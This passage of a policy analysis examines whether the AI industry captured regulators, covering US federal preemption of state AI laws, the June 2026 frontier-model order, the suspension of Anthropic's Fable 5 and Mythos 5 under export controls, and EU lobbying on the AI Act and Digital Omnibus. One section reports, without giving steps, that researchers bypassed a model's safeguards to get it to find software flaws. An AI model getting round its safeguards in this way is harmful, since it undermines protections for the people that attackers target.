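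These are good reasons to replace state rules, but weaker reasons to remove them without a replacement. Suppose state laws prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost companies $30 million, of which $20 million is duplicated paperwork. A federal law with the same protections would save companies the $20 million and keep the public just as safe. Preemption alone would save them the full $30 million but allow the $100 million of harm. People who think the state laws prevent almost no harm would reject the $100 million figure and consider preemption alone a gain.

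Preemption can also be partial. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Companies prefer a ceiling, because a floor still leaves them with up to fifty sets of additional rules. But Congress rarely acts, so a ceiling set in 2026 could remain in force years after changes in the technology had made it outdated.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The clause exempted general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws that made AI easier to deploy, but it created no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

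The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its contents concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban on state AI laws a condition of federal broadband grants. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had already written to Congress opposing the House version. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year ban that exempted such laws and child safety laws. She abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

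That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Once Blackburn's deal had collapsed, supporters gained nothing by casting a losing vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove the clause. Many of the 99 senators would probably have accepted some form of preemption.

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic opposed it. In a New York Times essay that month, Dario Amodei called it too blunt and warned that passing it without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state nor national rules. He wanted Congress to require transparency from developers instead. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December.

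### The December 2025 order and the bills of 2026

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on indirect pressure. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also asked two federal commissions to look for ways to override state rules with existing federal powers, and told presidential advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchases of AI.

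The task force can argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on trade between states, but that argument has been harder to win since 2023. That year the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs, even though almost all the pork sold there came from other states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase a state AI law. It has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

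The Justice Department has taken a company's side in at least one case. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated systems). This helped xAI, but the president had already criticised the Colorado law in his December order, so the department was also carrying out announced policy.

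The White House sent Congress a four-page set of legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026 (treeofwoe, *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, 2026). The most detailed attempt at a bargain came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

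The draft was a much better offer to the public than the moratorium, because its audits would be twice as frequent as those Illinois will require from 2028 and its freeze would expire. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A three-year freeze starting in January 2027 would probably have suspended the New York and Illinois laws on the day they took effect and kept them suspended until 2030.

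According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, and the dispute over Colorado's law was still in court. Preemption therefore remains a proposal in December 2026. California's law is in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois are due to take effect on 1 January.

### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy, and several companies asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily give the federal government access to their models in return for relief from state laws. It counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws that affect frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to regulate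 how companies build models and the states to police harmful uses.

| Federal text | Where it matches the requests | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocks state laws on AI models | Also blocks laws on automated decisions, and creates no federal testing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Aims at a single national standard | Cannot override a state law by itself |
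| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Freezes state laws on development, much as Andreessen Horowitz wanted | Lasts three years and adds audits |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Sets up voluntary federal access to models, as OpenAI proposed | Gives no relief from state laws |

The similarities are more in aims than in wording. The moratorium went well beyond what Google and OpenAI had requested, and it resembled the R Street Institute's 2024 proposal for a "learning period" without new AI rules. Voluntary testing did not originate with OpenAI either, since the US AI Safety Institute had signed its first testing agreements in August 2024. No federal sponsor has made a public admission like Scott Wiener's about SB 1047.

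Some of the world's largest companies have sought preemption of state AI laws for well over a year, and a sympathetic president and a super PAC network have supported the same goal. The companies have not obtained it, which is strong evidence that they do not control Congress.

### How the June 2026 order changed in twelve days

The executive order on access to frontier models is the clearest example of companies changing a federal text. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House had reportedly shown the draft to private-sector representatives two days earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks spoke to Trump between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, and Trump postponed the signing (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI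 executive order*, 2026).

Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation." Sources told Semafor that the companies succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. According to PYMNTS, Musk publicly disputed suggestions that he had pressed the administration to shelve the order. The industry was divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured the voluntary testing system, according to Fortune (2026).

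On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model." The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners," which the developer and officials choose together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. A clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing.

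The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions of the order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable changes. The review period was cut from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role in consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war," because Trump had signed practically the same document.

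The sequence satisfies part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, though it would be weak capture at most. People with a stake in the industry objected to a draft, and within twelve days the government's time with a model fell by two-thirds. Harm to the public is harder to establish. Thirty days is short by one possible yardstick, the 90 days that Google's security researchers normally give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. But partners would get the model before the general public did, so defenders would have longer than 30 days. The framework was also voluntary, so a developer could have refused either period.

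### How Anthropic's models went offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used substantial powers that did not depend on it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

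On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

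Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Giving a foreign national access inside the United States can also count as an export, which is how an export law stopped Americans from using a domestic product. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one with such a broad effect.

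The reasons remain disputed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the one working attack in the report. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the government's letter instead cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A person close to Anthropic told reporters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China.

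Both explanations can be true, because a way around the safeguards matters more if a hostile government is likely to use it. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government has not published evidence that it was serious.

Semafor reports that Amazon was not the only company to warn officials. The government acted against Anthropic partly on information from other companies, so the affair was not simply a case of government acting against the industry. Outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly officials checked that information. Amazon develops its own models, but it had little reason to sabotage Anthropic because it has invested billions of dollars in the company and sells access to Claude.

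On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American institutions. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said CAISI had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only public source for this, because the White House had told CAISI that month to stop publishing.

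The settlement increased both the government's control over Anthropic and its reliance on the company. Anthropic promised earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms are undisclosed, and that Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

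Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would be based on how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find the technique. Governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass justifies action, so they may well adopt this one. The criteria are sensible, and the companies have more relevant experience than almost anyone else. But the companies would be helping to set the threshold for government action against their own products, so independent researchers should check the scores.

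### Licensing without a licence

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos. The administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The criteria for approval were unclear. Officials cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July.

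Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, argues that this is licensing in practice. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In a longer article for the Center for American Progress, he accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when everyone else may have it.

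The argument depends on what a developer expects to happen if it refuses to cooperate. Suppose cooperation delays a release by 30 days, while refusal carries a 25% chance of a ban lasting 200 days. Refusal would delay the release by an average of 50 days, so a company that cared only about speed would cooperate. No official would have to threaten it, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

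Conner's diagnosis has support from people with different politics, including the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation and published a similar argument in June. The system nevertheless lacks much of what a licensing statute would normally include, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system through the June order, because the order invoked no statute that would permit one. Anthropic objected to the method, saying on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

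### Favouritism and the missing documents

These events are hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI industry has captured the whole federal government. Technology companies had "bet heavily" on Trump's hands-off approach, and some in the industry now wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

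Some companies may still have had more influence than others. Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to the president before he postponed the order. Anthropic, which was already in a public fight with the Pentagon, received its directive three days after launch.

OpenAI's treatment is evidence that Anthropic was not the only target, as Lee (2026) suggests in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. But officials did not treat the two companies equally. They asked OpenAI to limit its model before launch, and it could serve approved customers while it waited. Anthropic had to switch off models that customers were already using, and could not offer them to anyone for two weeks. Officials may have favoured OpenAI, or learned from the disruption in June that intervening before a release was better.

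In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other available models had the same capability, whether his department had judged every model by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. The action would look like ordinary security policy if only Anthropic's models had exceeded a standard that officials applied to everyone, but favouritism would be the more likely explanation if a competitor's model had also exceeded it and stayed on sale. One of the four was Obernolte, whose draft bill would have given federal rules precedence over state ones.

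The administration finished its secret framework for these decisions in August but would not disclose who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September, a lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project led the government to release 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly," according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

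On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they total 60 pages and include a seven-page document dated 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The government claimed exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged internal documents. It said it could not separate out any part for release.

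Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a test of hacking skills would show foreign governments what American officials fear most, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Those reasons do not apply to deadlines, rights of appeal or the legal authority for the system, which Protect Democracy also requested. The list of trusted partners is harder to judge, because publishing it might help attackers choose targets, but early access can be a large commercial or political advantage. Conner imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democrats.

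Without these records, outsiders cannot tell which models the NSA has designated, whether xAI, Meta and Google face the same demands as Anthropic and OpenAI, or whether officials have ever rejected a trusted partner that a developer wanted. They may also be unable to tell whether the security programme is even-handed or rewards the president's allies. Some companies probably know, because the June order told officials to design the framework with AI developers.

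## How companies shaped the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union adopted a binding law on advanced AI before any American state did. Journalists and campaigners have obtained many of the documents companies sent to officials about the law. Companies had four chances to influence the rules: the AI Act, a code of practice that spells out some of its duties, technical standards that spell out others, and a 2026 law that postponed part of the Act.

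### The AI Act negotiations

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and placed few or no requirements on most others. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because they have many uses. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators argued over whether to regulate the models themselves.

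OpenAI had begun lobbying by June 2022, when three of its staff met Commission officials. That September it sent officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo (2023) obtained through freedom of information requests and described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although someone could use it in a high-risk way. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exceptions for modest tasks in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check.

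In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that gave OpenAI most of what it wanted. The text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, left out the amendment OpenAI had opposed, and exempted systems that merely assist a human decision. But it created a category of "foundation models," whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category and that it had sent its comments at policymakers' request.

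OpenAI's main argument was reasonable for a law that regulates AI by its uses, because a company that ranks job applicants knows more about them than the model's developer does. The argument also suited OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which all wanted the strictest duties to fall on their customers. The documents show that the Parliament's text matched OpenAI's requests, but not that legislators would have chosen differently without OpenAI.

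The Parliament then had to agree a final text with the member states. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters story in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. The three governments also wanted to give companies some leeway over sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

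Two European start-ups had argued for lighter rules. The founder of Germany's Aleph Alpha met the entire German cabinet at a retreat in August 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). France's Mistral had Cédric O, the country's digital minister until 2022, as an adviser and shareholder. In September 2023, O joined a committee advising the French government on generative AI. According to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a campaigner's article in Social Europe, he played a large part in shaping the French position.

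O had a financial interest in the outcome and access to the people deciding France's position, which makes his role more troubling than most moves from government to industry. But France had its own reason to protect Mistral, its best hope of competing with American developers, and might have taken the same position without him. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, so its independence was less secure than it looked. Officials who wanted lighter rules in order to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies had good reason to want to know about those talks.

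The negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding duties in December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold that American states later chose.

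The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in *Byte by byte* (November 2023) that big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models, but the deal reached in December included some. The group later claimed, more defensibly, that France, Germany and Italy had got most of the Parliament's proposed duties weakened. The Parliament would have made every foundation model developer assess risks, whereas the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk, and Mistral's models at the time probably fell below the threshold. Still, the three governments had asked for self-regulation, and the Act instead set binding duties backed by fines.

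### How the Code of Practice changed

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the detail about how to do so to a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance in another way.

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could comment. One of the experts was Yoshua Bengio, who had just supported California's SB 1047, so the Commission had not picked only people sympathetic to the industry.

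Developers still had better access than anyone else. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that about 30 model developers attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to insiders, never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text near the end of the drafting.

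Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. They did outnumber developers, but a participant who can talk to the drafters has more influence than one who can only vote for a question. Separate workshops for developers are easy to defend as a way to share expertise, since the drafters needed to know how developers test their models and some of that is confidential. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend, because the drafters could have removed trade secrets and let outsiders check the rest.

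The clearest match between a company request and a change in the drafts concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft each sent member states a paper asking, in identical wording, for assessment of this risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. That draft also replaced developers' duty to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others with a weaker duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information."

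The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept 16 commitments for models with systemic risk but replaced the performance indicators with tighter reporting. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission that the drafts were weakening the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

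The drafters justified the change on discrimination by saying that a developer cannot know every use of its model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for harm to people's rights. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2022, but independent experts could also have reached this view themselves. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* explains that the final Code was a compromise. Developers do not always have to assess discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, but in addition to the risks they must always assess, each must draw up its own list of risks that could be systemic. Whether that list includes discrimination depends largely on the developer's judgement.

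The identical wording shows that two competitors either coordinated or copied from the same trade association. It does not show that the drafters changed the text in response, and none of them has said they did. But when the Commission received the final Code, Benifei said that developers "obtained important concessions," according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He also said legislators had secured protections for fundamental rights and copyright.

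Developers had influence partly because the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a Code nobody signed would be "a joke," so the drafters had to give companies enough to make them sign. A company that could credibly threaten to refuse did not need to persuade anyone that a measure was unwise. The binding Act limited that threat, because a company that refused the Code would still have to meet the Act's requirements and prove its compliance without relying on the Code.

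The consultants who supported the drafting also had ties to developers. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while it was working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Nobody has identified a summary that left out an inconvenient point, though such omissions were possible. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two campaign groups took their complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025.

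The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Meta, the most hostile company, refused to sign, which suggests that the concessions did not go as far as it wanted.

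### Private committees and the law's details

Technical standards set out how companies can comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, much as the Code does for general-purpose models. The standards have more legal force because authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the matching part of the Act, a presumption the Code does not give. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, develop the standards.

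Those bodies nominate the experts who write the text, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. A large company can send an engineer to meetings for years, but few charities can. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count in early 2025, more than half of the joint AI committee's members came from companies or consultancies. European groups representing consumers and trade unions may take part, but they have no vote on the final standard.

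A technical choice in a standard can determine what a legal duty means. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose a recruitment tool is right about 97% of the time for nine-tenths of applicants and 80% of the time for a minority that makes up the other tenth, or about 95% overall. The tool would meet a standard that required 90% accuracy overall, but not one that required 90% for every group. Legislators voted for the word "appropriate," but the committee writing the standard would in practice decide whether the minority got the same protection.

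Company engineers may well know best which tests work, but few people outside the committee can check what they say, so Reiss would want outsiders to watch this closely.

So far the committees have affected the law mainly by being late. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed it, along with a second deadline in August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that several others had gone out for public consultation that spring. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so frontier developers still work from the Code.

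### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The delays gave the Commission its main reason for reopening the Act. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The member states adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk rules would have applied (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

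*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays several of the EU's AI rules, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it does not delay the duties on general-purpose models. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment move 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, move a year to 2 August 2028. Providers of image and text generators already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as AI-generated.

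*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposal with papers from companies and their trade groups. CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and ITI, listed in the table, are trade groups whose members include the largest American technology companies.

| Request | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
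|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk rules until at least 12 months after standards or guidance appear (CCIA and DigitalEurope) | Start 6 or 12 months after standards or other support are ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Those final dates, whether or not standards are ready |
| Pause the whole Act (Meta) | Not proposed | Not adopted |
| End public registration of systems that their makers consider exempt from the high-risk rules (Dot Europe) | Accepted | Refused, though companies must enter less information |
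| Allow use of sensitive personal data to find bias in all AI systems (Google and ITI) | Accepted | Accepted where strictly necessary, with safeguards |

The registration rule addresses a weakness in the Act, which lets a company decide, for example, that its recruitment tool does only minor preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk. If the company must register that decision publicly, a journalist or a rejected applicant can challenge it. Without registration, outsiders might never learn of it. The Commission had accepted the companies' position, but the Parliament and the member states kept the rule.

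The final law also removed an incentive for companies to delay the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, slow work on the standards could have postponed the rules until the final dates, and many of the people writing the standards work for companies that would have gained from a delay. No evidence has emerged that anyone slowed the work on purpose. Now that the dates are fixed, companies have a reason to finish the standards, because they will have to comply with the rules whether or not the standards are ready.

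Other changes were unfavorable to some companies. The law bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. It also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the power to inspect the company's premises.

### Standards, Washington and lobbyists

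Missing standards are the best explanation for the delay. The standards committees missed their first deadline seven months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Some member states had still not named an enforcement authority in 2026. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. But missing standards cannot explain the attempt to end registration, because filling in a public database requires no technical standard.

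The US government also wanted the Act weakened. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to criticise the Code and, according to Bloomberg, to press for a pause of the Act. This pressure may have made the Commission keener to show flexibility. But the letter's main target was the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025 as planned. The EU delayed a different part of the law, so American pressure is at most a partial explanation for the delay.

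American and European companies openly and repeatedly asked for a delay to the rules. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in their most recent figures.

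These totals come from the EU's transparency register and are rough. Organisations estimate their own spending and generally report it in bands. If 100 companies each reported a band €100,000 wide, the true total could vary by €10 million. The figures are often a year or more out of date. Like the American totals, they cover many subjects besides AI and exclude lobbying at other levels of government, including the most important lobbying of 2023, which took place in Paris and Berlin.

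Counts of meetings have similar problems. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament declared in 2023, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, according to Social Europe. Between the 2024 election and January 2026, Meta had 38 meetings with members of groups that the campaigners class as far right, compared with one in the previous term. Part of that increase probably reflects better records, because every member has had to publish meetings with lobbyists since late 2023. Those groups also gained seats in 2024. In these counts, a ten-minute greeting is equal to a two-hour session on draft amendments.

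### The delay against the three-part standard

The Commission's case for delay is strong. Without the Omnibus, a small company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have had to show from August 2026 that its product was accurate and robust, with no European standard to define those terms and perhaps no national authority to ask. It could have paid lawyers to guess what the terms meant and redone the work once the standard appeared, or taken the product off the market. A large competitor could afford to do the work twice, so enforcing the rules on time might have created the kind of entry barrier that critics of AI regulation fear. The public would have gained little from duties that nobody was ready to enforce, and the main duties will still apply eventually.

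Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove. One such account is that the delay was worthwhile if it saved more than the harm it allowed. The European Commission estimated in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. Attributing all of that to the 16-month delay, which favors the Commission, gives savings of about €220 million to €325 million a year, or roughly 50 to 70 cents for each person in the EU. The delay would have been a mistake if timely rules could have prevented more harm than that. One large scandal over automated benefit decisions could cost that much, though rules without standards or enforcers might not have prevented it.

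The Commission did not make this comparison in an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested." Yet it could have compared the original dates with a shorter delay, a delay for small companies only, or temporary guidance. Some of the harm may also outlast the delay. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore escape rules that would have covered it under the original timetable.

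The second requirement is a shift from the public interest to the industry's. The delay certainly helped companies, but whether the public lost depends on the comparison the Commission did not make. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. He calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. Some people who wanted lighter rules therefore also felt they had lost.

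On the third requirement, the companies' intent is easy to show because they said what they wanted, but it is harder to show that their lobbying caused the delay. With almost no standards ready by August 2026, the Commission would probably have proposed some delay even if no company had asked for one. Lobbying might have made it longer, but nobody has published evidence of what length officials first had in mind, so the delay does not meet the standard for capture.

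The proposal to end registration is stronger evidence of industry influence. It would have weakened public scrutiny, it matched a specific industry request, and the missing standards were not a reason for it. The Commission said it wanted to reduce paperwork, which the final law does to some extent while keeping the entries public. The evidence that lobbying caused the proposal is still indirect. The Commission held what it called "a large number of bilateral meetings" before drafting the package, and full minutes would show whether its officials had considered ending registration before the trade groups asked.
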